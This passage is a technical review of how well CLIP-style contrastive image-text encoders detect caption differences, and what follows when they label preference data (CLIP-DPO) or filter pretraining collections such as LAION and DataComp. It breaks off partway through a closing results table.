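The contrast is clearest for colours, because both kinds of edit use the same scenes. Across the 22 encoders, the group score for a changed colour ranges from 17.2% to 52.4%. For swapped colours, every encoder except DreamLIP scores at most 5.8%. An encoder only has to register that something blue has appeared when a red tin turns blue. If a red tin and a blue bottle swap colours, both colours are present before and after, and the only change is which object has which colour.

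The kind of edit poorly predicts how clearly an encoder will separate the two captions in a given pair. It accounts for only 3.7% of the variation, and the combination of scene and kind of edit accounts for another 16%. The same edit can be easy to detect in one scene and hard in another. The same scenes also tend to be difficult for different encoders: 17 of the 80 scenes are among the hardest quarter for at least half of the encoders. Replacing one contrastive encoder with another may therefore leave many of the errors in place.

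Encoders miss somewhat more differences when captions are longer. Delisle and Perona wrote each caption at three lengths, with medians of 4, 7 and 25 tokens, and kept the edited phrase identical. Most encoders lost two or three points of group score between the shortest and longest captions, and the large SigLIP 2 model fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. All the captions fit within CLIP's limit of 77 tokens, so truncation cannot be the cause. The edited phrase makes up less of a longer caption and so has less influence on the caption's single vector. Answers in preference data often run to several sentences, so a wrong detail in one would have even less influence.

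### Does a score below chance mean a preference for the wrong caption?

Delisle and Perona interpret the low scores on swaps as a sign that encoders "systematically prefer the wrong assignment rather than guess". That would be the worst case for a curator, because it would put $q$ below one half. But a group score can fall far below chance for another reason, as their analysis of an older benchmark shows.

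What's Up consists of photographs of two objects in different positions. When one object was on the other, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored the caption with "on" above the one with "under" 92.2% of the time. When it was under the other, CLIP scored the "under" caption higher only 22.3% of the time. It also scored "left of" above "right of", and "in front of" above "behind", whatever the photograph showed. Its accuracy over all the photographs was 51.2%, close to chance, but its group score, which counts a set only if every photograph in it is matched correctly, was 1.2%. An encoder that always picks the same caption is right about one image and wrong about the other, so it gets half the images right but fails every set. Thrush and colleagues had suspected something similar in 2022, when most models scored zero on sets whose two photographs came from the same series.

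The geometry of the scores shows when this happens. Let $x_0$ and $x_1$ be the vectors of the two images and $y_0$ and $y_1$ those of their captions. Write $\delta=x_0-x_1$ and $d=y_0-y_1$ for the differences, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages. Both images then score higher with their own captions exactly when

$$|\bar x\cdot d|<\tfrac12\,\delta\cdot d,$$

and both captions score higher with their own images exactly when

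$$|\bar y\cdot\delta|<\tfrac12\,\delta\cdot d.$$

The product $\delta\cdot d$ measures how well the change in the image agrees with the change in the text. The left side of the first condition is the two images' shared preference for one caption. In CompoSET, the vectors of an original image and its edited version have an average cosine similarity of 0.986, so $\delta$ has a length of only about 0.17. Even if the two changes agreed perfectly, the right side could not exceed 0.084 times the length of $d$, and a mild shared preference for one caption is enough to outweigh that.

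This also explains why all 22 encoders did worse on CompoSET's text score than on its image score, while CLIP did much worse on Winoground's image score than on its text score. CompoSET's two images are nearly identical, so the same caption usually scores higher with both, which lowers the text score. In Winoground, the captions are nearly identical but the photographs are not, so the same photograph usually scores higher with both captions, which lowers the image score.

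More direct evidence on swapped colours suggests that CLIP often fails to distinguish the correct caption from the wrong one, rather than consistently scoring the wrong one higher. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, used artificial scenes with two objects to test whether CLIP matched each image to a correct caption or to one with the attributes exchanged. Its accuracy on three collections was 56%, 51% and 50%. On SugarCrepe's swapped attributes, CLIP models other than the two trained on the least data scored between 57% and 75%. An encoder that consistently scored the wrong caption higher would fall below 50% in such tests.

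A fixed preference can still reverse labels for part of the data. Suppose a curator has equal numbers of photographs with an object on a table and under it, each with one "on" caption and one "under" caption. At the rates measured on What's Up, CLIP would label 57% of the caption pairs correctly. It would mark "on" as better in 85% of all pairs, and 78% of the labels for objects under a table would be wrong. A model trained on these labels that can tell the two situations apart would learn to prefer the wrong caption for objects under tables. Real photographs probably show more objects on tables than under them, which would raise the average accuracy but leave the rarer case just as badly labelled.

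The measure closest to a curator's task is therefore how often an encoder chooses the correct one of two captions for an image, calculated separately for the images that each caption correctly describes. The What's Up analysis reports this. SugarCrepe also compares two captions for one image, but it has only one image per pair of captions, so its averages could hide the same pattern. CompoSET's published scores give only a range for this accuracy across all images. The best text score was 24.5%, which is the share of items where the encoder chose the correct caption for both images. It may have been right about one of the two images in anywhere from none to all of the remaining items, so it chose the correct caption for between 24.5% and about 62% of the images.

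### Where the information gets lost

Contrastive training does little to teach an encoder which attribute belongs to which object. To test how well a model can do without this knowledge, Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled the words in the captions of two standard image-search collections and, separately, cut the images into strips or squares and rearranged them. Most models still matched captions with images almost as well. The task evidently doesn't require word order or layout, and it is very close to the one on which CLIP trains, so a model can do well in training while ignoring both.

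The shortcut could affect several parts of the model, including the text encoder, which has to compress a caption into a single vector. Diwan and colleagues paraphrased both captions of each Winoground set and tested whether a linear classifier could separate the two groups of paraphrases. It could in more than 80% of cases for LXMERT and UNITER, two other image-language models, but in only 3.5% for CLIP. A small neural network could distinguish the captions using CLIP's text vectors, at about 10 points above chance, so the vectors still contain a little of this information.

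Information about negation is clearly lost first in the text encoder. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors for affirmative and negated captions about the same object overlap, while an ordinary sentence encoder keeps them apart. Because CLIP's text vectors barely contain the difference, changing how they are compared with images won't recover much of it.

CLIP's image and text encoders both record which colour belongs to which object, but in directions that do not line up, so the cosine similarity does not capture it. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's vectors to name the colour of a particular object, such as the cube in a scene with a cube and a cylinder. On combinations absent from training, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from the image vector and 100% from the text vector, where chance was 12%. On the same kind of scenes, CLIP itself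 was close to guessing when it had to choose between captions.

Comparing this result with chance overstates it. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to detect attributes without tying them to objects, and classifiers on those vectors still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. These are the relevant baselines for the 96% and 100% in the main result. The scenes were also simple, and accuracy from the image vector fell from about 90% to about 60% when there were more objects.

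The best support for the explanation comes from an experiment by Koishigarina and colleagues, who left both encoders unchanged and multiplied the text vector by a single learned matrix before comparing it with the image vector. Accuracy on colours in the cube-and-cylinder scenes rose from 58% to 95% on new combinations. The matrix cannot add details about the image that the image vector lacks, so that vector must already have contained information about which colour belonged to which object.

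A trained model that contains CLIP's image encoder therefore receives some information that the CLIP score leaves out. It may be able to learn that the tin is red and the bottle blue even though a CLIP scoring model cannot rank the two captions. The image vector barely reflects other differences. The earlier benchmark MMVP collects pairs of images with such differences, called "CLIP-blind" pairs.

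### What retraining has repaired

The oldest remedy is to add the missing foils to the training data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO with extra captions containing swapped words and with closely similar images. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on ARO's relation test and from 62% to 71% on its attribute test.

Hsieh and colleagues tested how much of such a gain remains when the foils are fluent. They compared NegCLIP with CLIP fine-tuned on the same collection without foils. The first column below shows results on swapped captions from the older, rule-based method, and the second shows results on SugarCrepe's swapped captions.

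| Model | Rule-based swaps (%) | SugarCrepe swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| NegCLIP | 94.4 | 75.3 |
| People | 100 | 99.5 |

NegCLIP scores close to human level on the rule-based captions. On SugarCrepe, it scores 12 points higher than the original CLIP, but ordinary fine-tuning on COCO accounts for more than 7 of those points; much of what NegCLIP had learned was to recognize badly made incorrect captions.

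CLoVe, a later encoder trained in a similar way, shows the same weakness. Of the 22 encoders Delisle and Perona compared, it scored highest on SugarCrepe (84.9%) and lowest on a revised version of that benchmark (56.1%). On CompoSET, its group score was 5.5% and NegCLIP's was 7.0%. Delisle and Perona present NegCLIP's score as a failure to transfer because a CLIP model with smaller image patches and more training data scored 7.8%. But NegCLIP did modestly better than CLIP ViT-B/32, which has the same architecture and scored 4.4%. It is unclear how much of that improvement comes from the foils, since the comparison includes no CLIP model with ordinary fine-tuning on COCO.

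Training an encoder to fix one weakness does not fix others. On NegBench's multiple-choice questions about COCO photographs, NegCLIP scored 28.6%, well below the original CLIP's 39.2%. Alhamoud and colleagues raised CLIP's score to 54.4% by fine-tuning it on tens of millions of synthetic captions with negation. Fine-tuning on the same images with their ordinary captions lowered the score to 34.7%, so the gain came from the negated text. With four options per question, 54.4% is still a weak basis for labelling data, and the model trained on negation also became slightly worse at ordinary image search.

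ConCLIP, an earlier model, was trained specifically on negation. Because its training data used only one sentence pattern for negation, it learned to give all negated captions nearly the same vector, regardless of which object was negated.

DreamLIP changed the captions instead of adding foils. A generative model wrote a detailed description of every training image, and the encoder learned to match each image with several short parts of its description. DreamLIP has the best scores on changed and swapped colours in CompoSET, and its group score does not fall as captions get longer. But its 18.6% on swapped colours is only about chance level, and it does no better than other encoders on swapped materials or on positions.

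The learned matrix of Koishigarina and colleagues needs the least computation of the repairs, and it works with image vectors that a curator has already computed. Trained on COCO, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 63% to 82% on ARO's relations and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps, about level with NegCLIP. It slightly lowered accuracy in recognizing single objects, and it did not improve CLIP's handling of spatial relations unless the training data included them.

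Changing how captions are scored, without any training, has helped least. Diwan and colleagues combined the scores of a caption and its paraphrases, on the theory that more varied wording would bring out the difference. This raised CLIP's group score on Winoground from 9.5% to 9.75%.

Contrastive encoders still do worst on differences in position. In CompoSET's detailed results, every encoder, including NegCLIP, CLoVe and DreamLIP, has a group score of 1% or less when an object moves or two objects trade places. CompoSET's comparison does not include the encoder that Kargi and colleagues retrained on captions with one false part.

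### Generative models on the same edits

Models that read an image and a text together do not have to reduce each to one vector before comparing them. Delisle and Perona gave 200 of their items to three commercial generative models and asked each model to choose between two captions for an image, and between two images for a caption. The models tended to favor one position over the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30% when it came second. Delisle and Perona therefore asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results.

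| Model | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 47.0 | 42.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5 | 16.0 | 12.0 |

By group score, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats the best contrastive encoder. By text score, which is closer to a curator's task, all three models far exceed the encoders' best result of 24.5%. The comparison is approximate because the encoders' figure covers all 1,776 items and comes from similarity scores instead of answers to a question.

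Smaller open models did less well. The researchers scored each caption by the probability the model assigned to it given the image, and the best of these models, Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters, had a text score of 36.5%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures probably understate what a current generative model can do.

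## What happened when a CLIP model ranked the preference pairs?

CLIP-DPO, a training method from 2024, used a contrastive encoder to label more than nine tenths of its preference data. Ouali and colleagues developed the method to reduce hallucinations, statements in a model's answer that the image does not support. Other teams were paying for GPT-4V, a commercial image-language model, to rank answers, but Ouali and colleagues objected that it was expensive, gave coarse grades and sometimes hallucinated too. A CLIP score takes little compute and can separate two answers that GPT-4V would grade the same. The models in the study are long outdated, but the paper documents the labelling step by step.

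### How well CLIP caught planted errors

Before labelling any data, Ouali and colleagues tested whether CLIP could tell a correct caption from a false one. They took 1,000 detailed captions and had GPT-4 write three false versions of each. The first added an object, the second changed an attribute and the third changed a relation. For a photograph of a black dog standing on grass, the first version added an orange ball, the second made the dog dark brown and the third had it sitting.

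The researchers then kept only the false captions that LLaVA-1.5, one of the models they wanted to improve, rated as more likely than the original. That left 61 captions with an added object, 76 with a changed attribute and 119 with a changed relation. CLIP scored the original caption higher in 83% of the added-object cases and in at least 59% of the cases in each of the other two groups. The paper does not name the CLIP model used in this test.

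Labels with an accuracy of 0.59 push training only weakly in the right direction, and on samples this small, that accuracy is barely distinguishable from guessing. The 83% result is consistent with SugarCrepe, where CLIP also did well on objects added to complete captions, and is far above what Kargi and colleagues measured for short descriptions.

The test shows that CLIP can correct some of LLaVA-1.5's mistakes, but not that CLIP is the better labeller overall, because it leaves out the 2,744 false captions that LLaVA-1.5 had not preferred to the original. Going by its probabilities over all 1,000 captions, LLaVA-1.5 avoided preferring the false caption in 94% of cases for added objects, 92% for attributes and 88% for relations. The best CLIP model reached 75% on SugarCrepe's replaced relations. If CLIP did about as well on the full set, it would make more errors on relations than LLaVA-1.5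 did.

### From 2.9 million images to 750,000 pairs

The images had already been used to train MobileVLM-v2, a family of small image-language models. Models from this family described each image in response to five different prompts. A language model then read the captions and wrote two questions per image, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. It never saw the images, so the answers it treated as right could be wrong if the captions were inaccurate.

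For the questions, the language model had already chosen the better answer, and CLIP only removed weak examples. For the captions, the CLIP scores determined which one was preferred. The scoring model was ViT-H/14 DFN, a large encoder trained on image-text pairs selected by another network.

Ouali and colleagues applied several filters to the captions:

- They used CLIP to sort the images into text, people, objects and scenes. Images of text received the highest scores, so the researchers discarded some of them to keep them from dominating the data.
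- They removed captions that scored below a threshold of about 28, on the scale where a cosine of 0.28 counts as 28.
- They removed long captions, because CLIP had trained mainly on short text. Later work supports this choice: *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that CLIP's text encoders favour the early words and summary sentences of a long text.
- They considered only pairs of captions with similar lengths and a score difference above about 2, and kept the pair with the largest difference for each image.

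These rules are so strict that the invented captions for the photograph of the dog and skateboard produce no pairs. The threshold of 28 removes the captions about the bicycle and the resting dog, which scored 26 and 24. The remaining three scored 31, 30 and 29, so no two differ by more than 2.

The minimum difference helps when CLIP barely detects what distinguishes two captions. Their scores are close, so the filter removes the pair instead of giving it an arbitrary label. But the trained model then gets fewer examples of that kind of difference, which can also matter. Li and colleagues trained one reward model on edits CLIP could detect and another on edits it could not. The two tied on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

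The filter doesn't remove pairs in which CLIP scores a false caption well above a true one, because they easily pass the minimum score difference. Since the researchers kept the pair with the largest difference for each image, a badly overrated false caption was especially likely to become the preferred answer.

The final dataset had 750,000 pairs, about 700,000 of which were caption pairs. Each caption pair came from a different image, so roughly three quarters of the original images contributed none. In one published example, the preferred caption mentions an Apple computer and a laptop on a desk, and the rejected one mentions a laptop and a desktop computer. Both could be true of the same photograph, and the visible difference is that the preferred caption names a brand. The paper reports no human check of how many labels were correct.

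### What the hallucination results consist of

Ouali and colleagues trained four models on these pairs for one pass through the data and tested them on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark with human annotations. In the first part of AMBER, a model describes images, and CHAIR is the percentage of the objects it mentions that are not in the images. In the second part, the model answers yes-or-no questions, and F1 combines its precision and recall. The AMBER score is the average of F1 and 100 minus CHAIR.

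| Model | CHAIR (%, lower is better) | Descriptions with a hallucination (%) | F1 (%) | AMBER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.8 → 3.7 | 36.4 → 16.6 | 74.7 → 82.9 | 83.5 → 89.6 |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 3.8 → 4.2 | 8.9 → 10.8 | 66.5 → 74.9 | 81.4 → 85.3 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 4.8 → 4.7 | 11.1 → 13.1 | 76.7 → 80.3 | 86.0 → 87.8 |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 4.4 → 4.0 | 10.4 → 10.1 | 74.1 → 80.5 | 84.9 → 88.3 |

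LLaVA-1.5's descriptions improved. The share of descriptions containing a hallucination fell by more than half, while the share of annotated objects they mentioned fell only from 51.0% to 47.8%. The MobileVLM-v2 models hallucinated much less before training, and their descriptions changed little. The smallest one hallucinated slightly more after training, and the 3.9-point rise in its AMBER score came entirely from the yes-or-no questions.

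The F1 figures can mislead because F1 is calculated for only one of the two possible answers. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that this answer is correct for about two thirds of the questions. A model that always gave it would have an F1 of about 80%, well above the untrained LLaVA-1.5's 74.7%. After training, LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer more often. Its accuracy rose from 62% to 82% on questions where the answer was correct, but fell from about 91% to about 70% on the others. The average of the two was 77% before training and 76% after.

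Most of LLaVA-1.5's gain in F1 thus seems to come from giving one answer more often, not from getting better at telling true statements from false ones. The same average rose by about two or three points for the three MobileVLM-v2 models, so they did improve somewhat. HA-DPO, a competing method that used GPT-4 to build its pairs, raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 to 80.5% but lowered its accuracy from 72.0% to 68.3%.

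These results don't show whether the models inherited CLIP's weakness on relations. The paper gives only totals for the yes-or-no questions, with no separate figures for attributes or relations, and CHAIR counts only objects. CLIP also did best on objects in the researchers' own test, so a model could learn false relations from the labels without changing its CHAIR score.

### What changed with a different scoring model

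Ouali and colleagues repeated the experiment on MobileVLM-v2 1.7B with four scoring models. The table also shows the model's average on six general benchmarks and its average accuracy on nine image classification datasets.

| Scoring model | AMBER score | General benchmarks | Classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 81.4 | 64.2 | 33.9 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 79.8 | 63.0 | 42.3 |
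| ViT-H/14, trained on LAION-2B | 84.3 | 63.7 | 44.2 |
| SigLIP-L/16 | 85.0 | 63.2 | 43.9 |
| ViT-H/14 DFN | 85.3 | 63.8 | 43.7 |

Training with OpenAI's original encoder as the scoring model made the AMBER score worse. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of scoring model affects how much the trained model hallucinates. The gap between the best and worst encoder is 5.5 points, which is larger than the 3.9 points gained from the method.

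The comparison doesn't show which blind spot, if any, caused the loss. The paper doesn't split these AMBER scores into their two parts, so the loss could come from the descriptions, the questions or both. It also reports no repeated runs and does not mention adapting the thresholds to each encoder. Encoders give different ranges of scores, so a threshold of 28 could leave a different number and mix of pairs for each.

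MobileVLM-v2 contains a CLIP ViT-L/14 image encoder, so the worst of the scoring models was also the one most similar to the trained model's own encoder. It may have been unable to correct mistakes that the trained model shared, or it may have scored captions less accurately because it was smaller than the two ViT-H/14 encoders.

The study also lacks a control in which the preferred caption is chosen at random. Without one, the study can compare the four encoders with one another, but it can't show how much of the change comes from CLIP's ranking and how much from further training on this kind of data.

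The researchers also tested other losses. With the DFN encoder and $\beta=0.3$, ordinary DPO gave an AMBER score of 83.3, and adding label smoothing gave 83.1. This is consistent with the calculation that smoothing weakens the effect of wrong labels without reversing it, but a difference this small may be noise.

### A classification test with another contrastive encoder

The largest gains were in image classification, where the average for MobileVLM-v2 7B rose from 41.6% to 54.5%. Its score on a collection of flower photographs rose from 11.5% to 35.8%. In these tests, the trained model described the main object in an image, and SigLIP's text encoder then found the class name closest to that description. Ouali and colleagues chose SigLIP to avoid evaluating the model with an encoder similar to the one that had labelled its training data.

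SigLIP is also a contrastive encoder, so it may give higher scores to the same kind of wording. If CLIP tends to score captions higher when they name a brand or a breed, training on its labels would make the model use such names more often, and SigLIP can more easily match a caption to the right class when it names the breed. Wording alone can't explain the gain, since the model has to name something close to the right flower. But the test measures recognition of single objects, which is what contrastive encoders do best, and doesn't show whether the model learned their errors about relations.

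### Why lower scores elsewhere do not prove inheritance

Accuracy fell on some general benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5 dropped from 62.0% to 59.3% on GQA, whose questions require compositional reasoning about images, and from 58.2% to 56.4% on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. MobileVLM-v2 1.7B lost 4.3 points on TextVQA. These declines might look like blind spots passed on through the data, because CLIP is weak on relations and Ouali and colleagues had discarded many images of text.

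The declines were not consistent, however. GQA accuracy rose slightly for MobileVLM-v2 1.7B and hardly changed for the two larger models in that family, which also lost only 0.1 to 0.2 points on TextVQA. If the models had learned a wrong order from the labels, the declines should have been more widespread.

DPO can also lower GQA accuracy when CLIP has no part in the labelling. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained the same version of LLaVA-1.5 on two other preference datasets. Its GQA accuracy fell from 62.0% to 59.8% with labels from GPT-4V and to 60.7% with labels from human annotators. The drop to 59.3% with CLIP's labels is only slightly larger. Most of the CLIP-DPO pairs were captions, so training mainly on descriptions may also have made the model worse at answering questions. Showing that the model inherited CLIP's blind spot would require separate results for questions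 about relations, before and after training.

### A score that combines CLIP with the model's own probabilities

In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024), LLaVA-1.5 wrote several candidates for each sentence of an answer. Each candidate's score was a weighted average of its CLIP score (weight 0.9) and the probability LLaVA-1.5 assigned to it (weight 0.1). At each step, the procedure continued from the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. The complete answers with the highest and lowest total scores became a preference pair. After a round of DPO on these pairs, the improved model generated new ones.

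The share of image descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 48.8% to 21.0% after three rounds and to 18.3% after five. Giving the CLIP score more weight also reduced hallucinations. After three rounds, the share was 40.8% with a weight of 0.1 and 21.0% with a weight of 0.9. GQA accuracy stayed at about 62% throughout, which is further evidence that CLIP labels don't necessarily reduce it.

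The CLIP score worked much less well alone than combined with the model's own probabilities. Zhou and colleagues report an average across several benchmarks of 66.6 for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, 67.5 with only the CLIP score, 68.5 with only the model's own probabilities, and 72.4 with both. A plausible explanation is that the two scores have different errors, so combining them corrects some of each.

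After the first round, the preference pairs became harder to rank. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers fell from 0.033 in the first round to about 0.025 in the second and stayed near that level. Zhou and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because pairs that are hard to tell apart strengthen learning. But if CLIP is also least reliable on the differences that remain, more of the labels will be wrong.

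The paper doesn't examine that possibility. It limits newly generated text to 74 tokens to fit CLIP's input, but its limitations section mentions only computing resources and model size. Its mathematical argument that the CLIP score improves training assumes that CLIP's vectors recover the underlying content of the image and text, an assumption that rules out blind spots. The scoring model also used the same image encoder as LLaVA-1.5, so any detail missing from that encoder's output was missing from the labels too.

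### How often CLIP agrees with labels from other sources

Later methods tend to give CLIP less control over the labels. *DAMA* uses CLIP to estimate how difficult a pair is, and Qiu and colleagues do the same with a combination of CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. In both cases, other methods had already chosen the preferred answer. If CLIP scores the rejected answer higher, the pair counts as difficult and gets more weight in training. An error by CLIP can therefore give a pair the wrong weight but cannot reverse its label.

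This design also let Qiu and colleagues compare CLIP's ranking with the existing labels in two datasets, BPO and VLFeedback. They used a large CLIP model with 8 billion parameters. In BPO, the rejected answers contain deliberate errors, for instance ones inserted by a language model. In VLFeedback, several models wrote the answers and GPT-4V rated them.

| Type of pair | BPO: CLIP agrees (%) | BPO: LLaVA-1.5 agrees (%) | VLFeedback: CLIP agrees (%) | VLFeedback: LLaVA-1.5 agrees (%) |
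|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 58.8 | 84.8 | 58.3 | 81.0 |
| Captions | 89.5 | 50.5 | 63.5 | 51.9 |
| Questions about text in images | 98.3 | 62.8 | – | – |

The two caption figures for CLIP are the most relevant to CLIP-DPO, whose candidates were ordinary captions written by models. CLIP agreed with 89.5% of the labels when the errors were planted, but with only 63.5% when models had written both captions. The 63.5% measures agreement with GPT-4V's ratings, which contain errors, so it is not an accuracy. It still suggests that tests with planted errors overstate how well CLIP labels pairs. CLIP-DPO's minimum score difference would probably raise the agreement rate by removing pairs with similar scores.

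Qiu and colleagues also split BPO into quarters by the difference between the CLIP scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and trained LLaVA-1.5 on each quarter separately. Before this training, 54.7% of the model's descriptions on one hallucination benchmark mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Training on the quarter with the largest differences lowered this only to 52.7%, while training on the quarter with the smallest lowered it to 41.3%. On AMBER's descriptions, the four trained models barely differed.

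A negative difference means that CLIP scored the rejected answer higher. CLIP's ranking contradicted about 23% of BPO's labels overall, so the lowest quarter probably consisted mostly of pairs that CLIP would have labelled the other way. On that benchmark, the most useful examples were therefore ones that a CLIP-based ranking would have reversed or a minimum-difference cutoff would have removed. This result comes from one dataset, but it suggests that CLIP-DPO's rule of keeping the pair with the largest difference for each image may select examples that do little to correct a model's subtler hallucinations.

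Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable scoring models, and that these may be unreliable on data very different from their training data. Even on familiar data, the method gives CLIP one fixed weight for each dataset. CLIP therefore gets slightly more than half of the weight on BPO's questions about images, even though it agrees with the labels there much less often than LLaVA-1.5 does.

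### CLIP scores in image generation

The same issue arises when the trained model produces images. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of a picture, notes that earlier work used existing scoring models for preference data without testing them systematically. Of the scoring models it compares, one predicts aesthetic quality from CLIP's vectors and another, PickScore, is a CLIP-based model trained on people's choices. Combining several such models may therefore be a less independent check than it appears.

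*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* uses CLIP only to confirm that the real photograph in each pair is better than the generated image. This filter removed more than a quarter of the pairs. Some of the removed pairs may have been bad examples, but others may have been correct pairs that CLIP ranked wrongly.

Papers that use a CLIP score directly as a reward discuss its weaknesses more openly. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) trains a captioning model with a reward built on CLIP and lists the limits this brings: a fixed text length, loss of fine visual detail and difficulty with spatial relations. It shows examples of the captioning model's failures but does not test whether the reward caused them.

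*Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) argues that such weaknesses may not matter much. It uses CLIP scores to train an image generator and acknowledges that CLIP is poor at counting and at matching attributes to objects. But the training compares each image only with others made from the same prompt, so CLIP's absolute scores can be inaccurate as long as they rank those images correctly. In a check with ten counting prompts, CLIP consistently gave the higher score when the number in the prompt matched the image.

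Using relative scores does not fix a blind spot, which by definition affects the ranking. Ten prompts are also very few. In CompoSET, a small CLIP model passed only 1.7% of the items in which the number of objects changed. Still, the generator got better at both counting and attributes, which would be surprising if CLIP had usually ranked the wrong images higher.

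## What do model-based filters keep, and what do they throw away?

The encoder that ranked the captions for CLIP-DPO had learned from image-text pairs that another network selected. Such selection is routine in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and most measurements of its effects come from that stage. Researchers can compare a model trained on the filtered pairs with one trained on the full collection.

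These results apply only partly to preference data. The findings about which examples filters remove should also hold for filters on preference data, such as CLIP-DPO's removal of low-scoring captions, but we can infer much less from them about wrong labels. Missing examples may also do more harm in pretraining, because a model trained from scratch learns only from the examples the filter kept.

### How LAION and DataComp filtered by CLIP score

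In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) collected images and their alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt-text is the description a page supplies in case an image doesn't load. They computed a CLIP score for each pair and dropped English pairs below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. This removed about 90% of 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion, including 2.32 billion with English text.

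DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filters, sets the share of image-text pairs to keep rather than a minimum score. Its standard CLIP filter keeps the top 30% of CommonPool, a raw collection of 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding minimum scores as 0.281 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.243 for the larger ViT-L/14.

A cutoff of 0.28 keeps fewer pairs with ViT-L/14 than with ViT-B/32. If Ouali and colleagues used one cutoff for every encoder, that could partly explain why OpenAI's ViT-L/14 did poorly in their comparison.

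Schuhmann and colleagues warned that automatic filters were "far from perfect" and would probably let harmful images through and remove other images by mistake. They also warned that the collection could amplify social bias in models, and advised against using it in deployed systems without checking for such bias. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on parts of this collection.

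### Which people and places the filter removed

Hong and colleagues checked what DataComp's standard filter does to different groups. They applied it with ViT-L/14 to 12.8 million pairs and compared pass rates, meaning the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept. CommonPool does not record who appears in its images, so the researchers had to impute (estimate) group membership:

- They searched the captions for identity words such as "woman", "Muslim" or "gay".
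- They ran 100,000 images through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, and used its estimates of gender and age for the roughly 11,000 images with exactly one face.
- They compared CLIP's vectors for those faces with its vectors for the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own gender and race.
- They detected the language of the captions and looked up the country of each website.

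Captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Websites from non-Western countries had lower pass rates than Western ones, and stock photo sites had the highest of any type of website. English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% for all captions, which raised the English share of the captions from 35.5% to about 57%.

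Hong and colleagues think the language result is also a problem for the multilingual part of LAION-5B. But Schuhmann and colleagues scored those captions with a multilingual version of CLIP, so the pass rates may differ.

The audit's main concept is exclusion amplification, in which a group that already has fewer examples also has a lower pass rate, so the filter widens the gap. Rekognition labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. The pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points, but because fewer than a third of the images passed, male faces were about 15% more likely to pass than female ones. Labelling faces by comparison with the Chicago photographs gave a similar result. There were 3,070 male and 2,444 female faces before filtering, a difference of 26%, and 847 and 608 after, a difference of 39%.

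The pattern doesn't hold for every group. Among people under 20, female faces were more common than male ones and passed more often. Images that the method labelled Asian had the lowest pass rate, followed in increasing order by White, Latino and Black, even though White faces were the largest group, at 66.8% of the images. The race labels also depend on CLIP's vectors, and Hong and colleagues interpret them as a measure of how CLIP groups faces, not as people's actual race.

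The filter also changed how often certain words appear with each gender. Captions that contained "technology" or "career" passed more often when they mentioned a man than when they mentioned a woman, and the reverse was true of "queen" and "girl". These stereotypes are therefore more common in the filtered training data than in the unfiltered collection.

These differences may not come from how CLIP treats the groups. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt-text, in which case even a perfect filter would keep more of their images. Hong and colleagues also didn't train a model on the filtered pairs, so their audit shows that the selection was uneven, but not that a trained model inherited the imbalance.

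### Why an accurate encoder can be a poor filter

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found in *Data Filtering Networks* that a CLIP model's own accuracy did not predict the accuracy of models trained on the data it selected. They used many CLIP models to filter the same 128 million pairs, then trained a new model on each selection. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing the main object in a photograph. One CLIP model with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's was just as good a filter.

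Fang and colleagues found that an encoder's value as a filter depended heavily on the quality of its own training data. They started with 10 million image-text pairs from a fairly clean collection and gradually replaced them with unfiltered pairs from the web. The encoders' ImageNet accuracy declined steadily as the unfiltered share grew, but even a small share was enough to make the pairs they selected only slightly better than unfiltered data. A likely reason is that training on mismatched pairs teaches an encoder to give mismatches high scores, which harms a filter more than a classifier.

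For their best filter, Fang and colleagues further trained OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 on 357 million image-text pairs with human-verified captions. They then fine-tuned it on three standard datasets, including COCO and ImageNet, and kept the 15% of CommonPool that it scored highest. The resulting dataset, DFN-2B, produced better models than earlier datasets did at DataComp's largest scale, which fixes the amount of computation.

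| Training data | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average over 38 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (the English part of LAION-5B) | 73.1 | 60.1 |
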